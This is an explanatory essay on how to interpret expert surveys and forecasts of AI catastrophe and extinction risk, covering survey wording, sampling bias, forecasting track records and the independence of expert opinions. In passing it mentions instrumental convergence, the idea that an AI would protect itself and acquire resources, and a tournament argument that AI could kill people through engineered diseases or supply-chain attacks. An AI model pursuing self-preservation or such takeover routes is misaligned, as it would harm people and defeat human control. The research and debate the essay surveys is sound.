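Prompted questions can also put sceptics off answering. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read AI Impacts' 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many of them took the perspective of "AI-doomer" researchers, and argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Dreyfus had refused Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire a decade earlier for much the same reason. If many sceptics refuse, non-response bias will add to any effect of the wording.

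The UCL team also had a point to make, and Tech Brew (2025) quotes its complaint that the "loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out a wide range of views among AI researchers. A team with the opposite view might have asked a prompted question and publicised a much more alarming number, though the UCL team's view doesn't make the 3% wrong.

### Most people can expect good results and still see a serious risk

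Some surveys measure only whether people expect AI's overall effect to be good or bad. In 2024, Pew asked 1,013 AI experts in the United States and 5,410 American adults what effect AI would have on the country over the next twenty years. It found the experts through the programmes of AI conferences. In the results, published in April 2025, 56% of the experts expected a positive effect, compared with 17% of the public.

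This large difference between experts and the public doesn't contradict the extinction figures, because Pew's question didn't separate hopeful experts who also feared a catastrophe from those who saw no danger.

The Cybernews poll of October 2026 asked the same people about both AI's overall effect and the chance of catastrophe. According to Playtech, 48.5% of the 103 researchers expected a good long-run effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. Yet Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than 40% put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. At least three in ten respondents must therefore have seen a 10% or higher chance of catastrophe without expecting an extremely negative effect overall.

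A third question in the same poll was about the main danger of the next ten years. The most common answer was malicious use by people (37.9%). Economic and political disruption came second (28.2%), ahead of AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The Delphi study, which ran from September to November 2025, has the most alarming numbers of any recent expert survey. Its experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. For the first risk on the list, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the mean estimate was 21.5%.

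The study defined catastrophe very broadly, which is why its probabilities are high even though five years leaves less time for things to go wrong than a century does. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something less measurable, such as democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion in 2005, so it would have qualified, though it didn't threaten the human species. This definition makes it much less surprising that false information had a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, even though nobody expects it to kill everyone.

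If you mistook these for risks of extinction, you would reach absurd conclusions. A 10% risk that repeated every five years would amount to an 88% chance over a century, and that would be from just one of the 18 risks. The study compares its results with forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as something closer to 800 million deaths. The tournament estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

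Adding up the 18 risks would also be wrong. If each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if one event would set off all of them. The study didn't ask for a combined figure and warns readers not to infer one.

The experts also answered questions about a second scenario, in which organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In that scenario, only five risks stayed above 10%, and the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. A news story that reports the 18 risks should therefore say which scenario they belong to.

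The choice of experts probably raised the figures too. The team could trace 163 of the 272 participants to its own invitations or to recommendations from colleagues. The rest came through professional networks or a public form where anyone could volunteer. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and all of them said they had expertise in it. The team acknowledges that specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects.

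### Company researchers and academics see different evidence

Severin Field and two colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in August and September 2025. Twenty interviewees named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but that 80% doesn't describe the whole profession. Field's team found seven interviewees by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviewers also raised the subject themselves, so the contrast with the UCL survey's 3% is hardly surprising.

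The interviews are more useful for explaining why company researchers and academics disagree. Every interviewee from a leading AI company described regular internal discussions of self-improving AI, which their managers often encouraged. One company researcher said people inside had watched earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. An academic said raising the same subject at a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

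Company staff may be better judges because they work closely with the newest systems, but participants also offered other explanations. Strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, so their opinions may have led them to join rather than come from working there. Companies also have to impress investors, while academics gain respect by criticising. The interviews can't show which explanation matters most, and they included too few people (seven current company researchers and nine academics) to measure the size of the gap.

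The two groups differ about training data as well as catastrophe. In the survey that Tech Brew covered, 25% of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were closer to the public, and even more likely than the public to want companies to get the original creator's permission.

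Some interviewees were both worried and sceptical. Sixteen of the 25 gave technical reasons to doubt that AI progress would become explosive, and at least 11 of those 16 must also have named automated AI research among the most severe risks.

Survey results may depend as much on what researchers have read as on where they work. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the 2025 study that linked concern to familiarity with safety concepts, found two clusters of opinion among 111 experts. As Intelligibberish summarises, one group sees AI as a "controllable tool" and the other as an "uncontrollable agent", and the second takes existential risk far more seriously. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources. A survey that included more experts who knew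 the concept would probably produce higher risk estimates.

### Two recent polls that deserve little weight

Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, about a month after Coxon resigned. Anyone who had published or contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning could qualify, even if it wasn't peer-reviewed. The sample probably wasn't random, and you can't tell which way it leans without knowing how Cybernews found the researchers or how many people declined.

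A percentage can also seem large when it represents only a few people. The 9.7% who expected an extremely negative effect were ten people. About six respondents thought that AI far beyond the best human experts already existed, which suggests that some of them misunderstood the definition or answered carelessly. If five such respondents were among the ten, they would account for half of the 9.7%.

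The press reported the poll in different ways. Playtech reported in its headline that almost 40% of the researchers wanted slower development of advanced systems. Alliancy wrote that more than half did, apparently by adding the 15.7% who wanted a temporary halt. Both readings are reasonable, but someone who saw both headlines might think opinion had shifted or that there had been two polls.

In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* gives the survey's definition of a catastrophe, which is advanced AI causing human extinction before 2050, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. This definition is clearer than most, and its deadline makes the answers easier to compare with those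 from other surveys.

The problem is the newspaper's sample of 50 experts. Omni doesn't explain how the newspaper chose them, and it reports no median. The highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. They may well have discussed the subject with one another, so it would be unwise to treat their estimates as independent. Other respondents considered the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to give a figure.

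The poll is best read as 50 quotations answering the same question. It shows that at least three Nordic professors are extremely worried and that informed people in the same region strongly disagree with them, but it can't show how common either view is. Reporting the refusals was still worthwhile, because when a survey accepts only numbers, respondents who think nobody knows must either guess or give no answer.

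The Cybernews result only slightly supports the larger AI Impacts survey, although the two are similar. In both, between 40% and just over 50% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to some kind of AI catastrophe. But a weak sample can give a nearly correct result by luck, and the two polls may share a bias if worried people are more willing to answer both.

### How to place a new survey

It helps to compare a new survey first with the most similar row in the table below. For example, a headline might announce that 60% of AI engineers "fear an AI disaster by 2031". If the pollster described the disaster to them and asked how plausible it was, the closest match is the Cybernews question about a major risk from a self-improving system within five years, which nearly 64% found at least somewhat plausible. The headline would then be nothing new. It wouldn't conflict with the UCL survey's 3%,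 because the researchers it surveyed had to name a worry of their own, or with Pew's 56%, because a plausible disaster needn't be the most likely outcome.

If two surveys match in every column and still disagree, the teams may have found their respondents in different ways or reported different averages. A real difference of opinion, or a change over time, is a likely explanation only if neither of these accounts for the disagreement.

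| Survey | Who answered | What they gave | Harm and time horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Probabilities for five outcomes | Bad or extremely bad effect, long run | Mean 31%, including 18% for extremely bad |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | A date for superintelligence | No harm mentioned | 92.5% said over 25 years or never |
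| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 373 machine-learning researchers | Probabilities for five outcomes | Extremely bad effect, long run | Median 2%, mean 7% |
| Pew, 2024 | 1,013 US experts | Overall direction | Effect on the United States, 20 years | 56% positive |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 published AI researchers | Probability of one event | Extinction or disempowerment, usually no time limit | 51% gave at least 10% |
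| UCL, published 2025 | Over 4,000 AI researchers | Main worry, in their own words | Any harm, no time limit | 3% named existential risk |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 | 25 interviewees | Views in conversation | Automated AI research, no time limit | 20 called it one of the most severe and urgent risks |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 | 34 to 163 risk specialists per risk | Probability for each of 24 risks | Over a million deaths, $100 billion or similar, five years | At least 10% for 18 risks |
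| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers, weak sample | Probability of one event | AI catastrophe, this century | Over 40% gave at least 10% |
| Svenska Dagbladet, November 2026 | 50 Nordic experts, weak sample | Probability of one event, or no estimate | Extinction or lasting loss of control, before 2050 | From low to 60–80% |

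## Judge how well researchers forecast

If most researchers believe something will happen, that is evidence for it only if they would be less likely to believe it when it wasn't going to happen. People who publish tide tables clearly pass this test, but we can't assume that AI researchers do, so it is worth comparing past predictions by them and similar experts with what happened.

### Almost twenty years of political predictions

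The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting. In a project that lasted almost 20 years, he asked specialists to estimate the probabilities of political and economic events. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), 284 experts made 28,000 forecasts.

Tetlock compared the experts with random guessing and with mechanical rules, such as predicting that a recent trend would continue. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert did only slightly better than guessing and slightly worse than rules that predicted more of the same. Optimists did no better or worse than pessimists.

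The experts' way of thinking affected how well they forecast. Tetlock called those who relied on one main idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many "foxes". *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that, on a scale where higher is better, hedgehogs scored −0.025, random guessing −0.01 and foxes 0.015. Foxes still did worse than a cautious extrapolation of each trend, which scored 0.035, and the best statistical models, which scored 0.07.

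According to CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book, specialists forecast about as well as educated professionals from other fields and better than university students. Forecasters generally overestimated the probability of change, and specialists did so more than the others.

Tetlock also found that the experts who appeared most in the media tended to be more overconfident, meaning that their predictions came true less often than their stated probabilities implied. He explained in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that an expert who wants media attention shouldn't be diffident. Reporters may prefer confident speakers, or frequent interviews may make people more confident. Either way, a researcher reporters often quote may well be a worse guide to the future than an equally qualified colleague they never quote.

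### How far this carries over to AI

Tetlock's experts predicted politics, and technology may be easier to predict. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* raises his results as an objection to its own survey and answers that, although single breakthroughs are unpredictable, long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular. AI researchers could use similar trends to forecast their own field. This defence works for questions with a trend to extend, such as how well AI systems will score on a test, but there is no such trend for whether AI will be good for humanity.

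Some of Tetlock's critics thought he had asked the wrong kind of question. *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) describes the economist John Cochrane's argument that nobody can do well at unconditional forecasts, but that specialists are good at conditional ones, such as how much a large stimulus would change a country's GDP. If he is right, an AI researcher may be worth trusting on what a system could do with ten times the computing power, but not on whether anyone will pay for that much computing power.

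AI researchers may not err in the same direction as Tetlock's experts either. His experts expected too much change, while AI researchers have often expected too little. Discounting every bold AI forecast because of his book would have made many of them less accurate.

### Five milestones and what happened

AI Impacts has asked researchers when AI will reach particular milestones and when it will be able to do everything. The table compares five of these forecasts with events up to late 2026. Each date is the point by which the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, according to the combined forecast.

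| Milestone | Survey | Forecast | What happened | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | About right |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | No robot had shown this by 2022 | Too early |
| Write a school history essay that gets a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got the top grade in a US school history exam that includes essays | About 3 years too late |
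| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeek reported that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student got 90 | About 25 years too late |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one with a Millennium Prize | 2023 | 2050 | In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | About 24 years too late, if the proof holds |

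Even if researchers were well calibrated, about half of all milestones would arrive before their 50% date. But the two mathematics forecasts were off by about 25 years, and the second was made only three years before OpenAI's announcement.

Only one forecast was too early, and it was for a physical task, folding clothes. Robots have since done this in company demonstrations, but those don't show that they can keep up with a shop worker. Perhaps researchers underestimate progress on text and mathematics and overestimate it in robotics, but five milestones are too few to establish that. The milestones aren't a random sample either, because the news covers machines that win contests rather than machines that still can't do chores.

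The wording of the surveys makes it easier to show that a forecast was too late than that it was too early. Grace and colleagues told respondents in 2023 that a task was feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year *if it chose to*. Once a machine has done the task, anyone who expected it later was wrong. But if no machine has done it, a researcher who predicted it by now can say that no laboratory tried hard enough.

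Other milestones are almost impossible to score. In 2016 researchers thought AI would be able to write a book good enough for the New York Times bestseller list by 2049, but sales also depend on publicity and the author's name, and an author who used AI might not admit it. They expected AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove publishable theorems it came up with itself, but not until about 2060. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical manuscripts might count, depending on how much people helped and how many results survive review.

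Researchers' revisions provide another test. A good forecaster should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, because they should already have made any revision they could predict. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, and the average date moved a year earlier. This suggests researchers had somewhat underestimated the pace of progress, though the revisions may all reflect one surprising year.

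Researchers may be able to learn from such mistakes. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. At first, AI experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated progress. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

### A tournament about catastrophe

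The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, has tested forecasters on AI more directly. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted threats from sources including AI, nuclear weapons and disease from June to October 2022. They worked alone at first and later in teams, where they could revise their forecasts after reading each other's reasons. The institute paid prizes for accuracy and for good written arguments.

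The institute could not check forecasts about 2100 in 2022, so it rewarded long-range forecasters for predicting what the other participants would say. This method, called *reciprocal scoring*, gives people a reason to think carefully, but it measures how well they predict each other's answers rather than how well they predict the future.

The researcher Hadshar and the institute report the median forecasts for AI. In these forecasts, a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

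| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Differences in how soon each group expected powerful AI explain little of this gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction rose to 1% and the experts' to 6%, so the experts' figure was still six times as high.

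Much of the remaining argument was about how AI could kill everyone. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down, and that people would fight back. Worried participants answered that an AI system could use many methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

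Even so, the two groups largely agreed on priorities. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe, so they may have given more to AI because they considered it more neglected.

### Four months of argument changed few minds

The institute had hoped that experts and superforecasters would persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although both had an incentive to share their best arguments.

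Karger and his co-authors say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm their existing views. People can do this more freely when they won't soon be shown to be wrong. In support of this explanation, the researchers found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

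Some participants blamed the tournament's format. In comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the question. His team had about a dozen people, most of them anonymous. Another participant had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in more depth. A more interactive format might have changed more minds, so the tournament doesn't show that argument can't resolve the disagreement.

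The experts may also have been unusually worried to begin with. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI risk as a priority. According to the comments, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so their 3% is weak evidence of what the field believes.

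Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. This would support the sceptics if people with that skill also forecast the distant future more accurately, but nobody knows whether they do. Superforecasters did best mainly because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, and they are a small group who had often discussed forecasts together.

### Accurate forecasters don't agree about the danger

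By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares what participants expected of AI with what happened. The first three rows of the table are standard tests for language models. The percentages are the chances participants gave to the result that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
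|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. But experts were less accurate on the climate questions. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by more than superforecasters did. A general habit of expecting rapid progress would explain both results, so the experts' smaller error on AI doesn't show that they understood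 technology better.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters in both groups didn't beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. This was partly because such rules do well on rare events that don't happen and quantities that change slowly, which many of the questions were about. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

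The institute then checked whether participants with good short-term records were more or less worried about the long term, and found almost no correlation. The most accurate people also disagree about extinction, so following them can't settle the argument. Skill at short-range forecasting may still help over longer periods, since CXO Advisory reports that Tetlock's better short-term forecasters also did better on long-term questions and outside their own fields.

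More results are due in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he has, this will be strong evidence that the experts judged AI's progress better, but it still won't show who was right about the danger.

### A panel that forecasts every month

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is a three-year series of monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute looks for prominent people, so the panel isn't a random sample of any profession. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people are surveyed repeatedly, the institute can see who changes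 their mind and will eventually be able to compare people's views with their accuracy.

When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed people in April and May 2026, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public. The experts' figure is close to the 56% that Pew found in 2024. Most of the institute's experts (72.7%) thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

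In two later rounds, experts forecast specific harms and benefits under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table combines median expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

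| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 (now 79) | 85 | 95 |
| US losses from cybercrime in 2031 (nearly $21 billion in 2025) | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

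Rapid progress would therefore bring larger benefits and larger harms. In the rapid scenario, experts expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently. They expected developing economies to be growing by close to 6%, about the same as in the 2000s. Some panelists feared that robots would take over the factory work that has usually made poor countries richer. Panelists expected average life satisfaction, now 5.44 on a 0-to-10 scale, to rise only slightly by 2040 however fast AI advances.

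The panel's 10% for catastrophe is easy to misuse. It matches the median for extinction or disempowerment in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, but the panel's catastrophe could leave nine tenths of humanity alive, and the figure applies only if progress is rapid. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a slightly higher figure, 12%, for the same kind of catastrophe without assuming rapid progress. The different mix of experts probably explains much of the gap.

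The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, so superforecasters who doubt that AI will wipe out humanity don't necessarily think it is safe.

### The panel's first forecasts look too low

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

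The conclusion is probably right, but this one result makes it look more dramatic than it is. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. This raised the record from 7% to 33%, but the number of problems solved by at least one model rose only from three to five.

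A second forecast is also coming true ahead of schedule. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

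### What the record can't show

These results suggest that experts underestimate how quickly AI will get better at tests, but it doesn't follow that they also underestimate its effects on society. Hinton's prediction about radiologists went wrong because he treated reading images as the whole job, and forecasts based on test scores can fail in the same way. A drug that AI designs still has to pass clinical trials and reach poor countries, and many panelists expected deaths from disease to fall slowly because of poverty and weak health systems.

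It also isn't clear whether correcting the error should make anyone more hopeful or more afraid. Someone who accepts the panel's median forecasts, gives rapid progress a 20% chance and otherwise expects slow progress would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%, and would expect an American life expectancy of 87. If she decides that she underestimated AI and doubles the chance of rapid progress to 40%, the chance of catastrophe rises to 5.2% and life expectancy to 89. She now expects both more benefit and more harm, so whether she should be more hopeful depends on how she weighs them.

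We can hardly score forecasts of extinction. The tournament's superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving to 2100 (counting only extinction from AI), and its experts gave it 97%. If humanity does survive, the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters will be about 1.03, so someone who began undecided between the two groups would end up only 50.7% confident that the superforecasters had been right. We could learn more from forecasts of smaller disasters, because these may happen soon enough for us to score the forecasts. The panel gave a one in four chance that, if AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, it will do so by 2031.

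Forecasters also need to know about more than machine learning. The tournament's teams argued about whether current methods would keep improving and whether developers could control the resulting systems, and AI researchers know a lot about both. But the teams also argued about whether governments would regulate AI well, whether companies would put it in charge of critical systems, and whether a disease could reach every human settlement. AI researchers are not experts on these questions, and a forecast of extinction depends on the answers to all of them.

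### Reasons to listen to researchers anyway

People can accept most of these criticisms and still defer to AI researchers, as Grace and colleagues do. They even count their own survey's framing effects as a sign of inaccuracy, but they argue that everyone has to rely on educated guesses, and that people who know the technology and have watched it develop are among those best placed to make them. They add that the average of many unreliable forecasts can be fairly accurate.

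The tournament partly supports this. Pooling forecasts improved accuracy, but it can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating AI progress. Experts also forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, though the climate results leave the reason in doubt.

Tetlock's study isn't a good reason to ignore experts either. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes from the book that experts are bad at forecasting, but other people are worse. A reader who dismisses researchers because of their poor record usually relies instead on a columnist's opinion or their own, and members of the public who tried the tournament's questions did much worse than the experts. The sensible alternative to an expert is a trend line when the question is about AI's abilities in the next few years. There is no trend line for extinction, and researchers' estimates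 of that risk deserve much less confidence, whether they are high or low.

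## Combine the evidence into an estimate

Suppose a newspaper reports that a safety researcher has left an AI company because she thinks its work could end humanity. The story quotes her and two members of her old team, who agree with her. It also quotes the professor who taught all three and a writer whose book all four admire. For balance, it quotes the chief scientist of a rival company, who calls the fear overblown.

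These people are invented, but suppose the story also cites three real results:

- In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher gave extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance.
- In the University College London (UCL) survey, 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry.
- On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100, if progress is rapid.

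Settling on 10% just because five experts are on one side and one is on the other, and because "10%" appears twice, would be hasty. That figure could turn out to be reasonable, but the reader doesn't have good grounds for it yet.

### Write the question down first

The question for this case is whether AI will cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, before 2100. It has no conditions, so the estimate has to account for both fast and slow AI progress and for whatever governments do.

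None of the evidence fits this question exactly. AI Impacts asked about the same event, but usually without a deadline. The panel had the right deadline but a different event, and its 10% assumes rapid progress. UCL didn't ask for a probability. The researcher who left said only that AI "could" end humanity. Writing the question down first lets you see these mismatches and stops you from switching to whichever question has the most striking number.

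### State what researchers believe, as a range

In the AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Two adjustments turn this into a range for the whole field.

The first adjustment is for wording. In 2023, the share was about five points lower for the version of the question with a hundred-year limit than for all versions combined. The same gap in 2024 would lower the 51% to about 46%.

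The other adjustment is for non-response. If worried researchers were twice as likely to answer as other researchers, 46% of respondents would correspond to about 30% of the field. If they were only four fifths as likely to answer, 51% would correspond to about 57%. Both ratios are judgement calls, and a reader who suspects a stronger bias would need a wider range.

You can then estimate that about 30% to 57% of researchers who publish at leading AI venues would give this outcome at least a 10% chance. The evidence supports this estimate of opinion much better than it supports any prediction of what will happen. The UCL result doesn't change the estimate, because a researcher can give this outcome a 10% chance and still name another worry first.

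### When a second expert adds nothing

Goldman (2001) argued in *Experts* that five people who agree are not always stronger evidence than one. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from the followers' opinions, however many followers there are.

A colleague's agreement with an expert is evidence for her claim only if he would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. Suppose an expert who is right 80% of the time says that a danger is real, and a colleague agrees. If he would have agreed nine times out of ten whether she was right or wrong, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.9, or 1. The chance that she is right stays at 80%, even though he doesn't always follow her. If he instead checks her work, always agreeing when she is right and catching half of her mistakes, his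 agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2, which raises the chance to 89%.

The main reply, from Coady (2007) in *When experts disagree*, is that a follower who can't judge a claim may still be good at judging whom to believe. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate this with people who are bad at forecasting the weather but good at recognising a reliable forecaster. If such people all repeat one forecaster's prediction, that is some evidence that she has a good record. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the reply persuasive. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for their belief in human-caused warming, they would know the field well enough to choose those colleagues sensibly.

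The reply is right, but its effect is limited. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett proposes asking whether you could have predicted the agreement. If you don't know whether a follower trusts the expert, the follower's agreement suggests that he does, which is useful evidence about the expert. Once you know that he has looked into the expert's record and trusts her, you can predict his agreement, so it adds no further evidence.

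Barnett also shows that people who have never met can count as a single source. In his example, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. If they all say that a chicken is male, the chance that it is male is 90%, the same as if one of them had said so. If just one person using a different but equally reliable method then says it is female, the chance goes back to 50%.

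### Shared laboratories, teachers and reading lists

The two teammates in the story have seen the same internal results as the woman who left. They can confirm that she describes those results honestly, which helps if readers doubt her. But misleading results would probably have misled all three.

It is hard to treat the professor and his three former students as independent sources. Goldman notes that two experts who have never influenced each other have very often both learned from a third. The professor's view may be excellent, and Coady would point out that three capable people chose to learn from him, but the story still presents one view four times.

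The book has a similar effect on a larger scale. If everyone in the story relies on its central argument, a flaw in that argument would make them all wrong, like the chicken-sexers. The same applies to sceptics. Ten researchers who dismiss the danger because of the same well-known essay provide little more evidence than one would.

The same applies to the reassuring quotation. The chief scientist's company sells AI, so you could have predicted what he would say. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This gap is a reason to give more weight to someone without a stake, though it doesn't show that any particular company-funded study is wrong.

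The most informative speakers are those you would have expected to say the opposite. A calm member of the safety team or a worried chief scientist at the rival company would have told you more than any of the six people in the story.

The five alarming quotations probably amount to about two separate opinions. The reporter also sought these people out because of a resignation, so the quotations are almost no evidence of how common the opinion is. Any new facts or arguments in them still deserve attention, but the estimate should stay at 30% to 57%.

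### Why 241 language models don't count as 241 opinions

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment, using the same wording. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

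The models' close agreement is a sign that they depend on common sources, so their average shouldn't be counted as a third independent "10%". If the 241 models were independent judges, the ordinary formula for sampling error would give their average a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, and nobody can know the risk of extinction that precisely.

Developers train these models on overlapping collections of text, and some of that text reports the surveys. The models mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or something similar in 18% of their written explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, modified by how developers train models to behave.

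Two of his results don't fit simple copying. The researchers' median in 2023 was 5%, half the models' figure. The typical estimate also rose with a model's price, from 7% at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end, and more expensive models tend to be more capable. Kauk considers it possible that capable models are starting to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but his data don't show this. A model could also pick up "10%" from the many articles that mention it, without copying any one survey.

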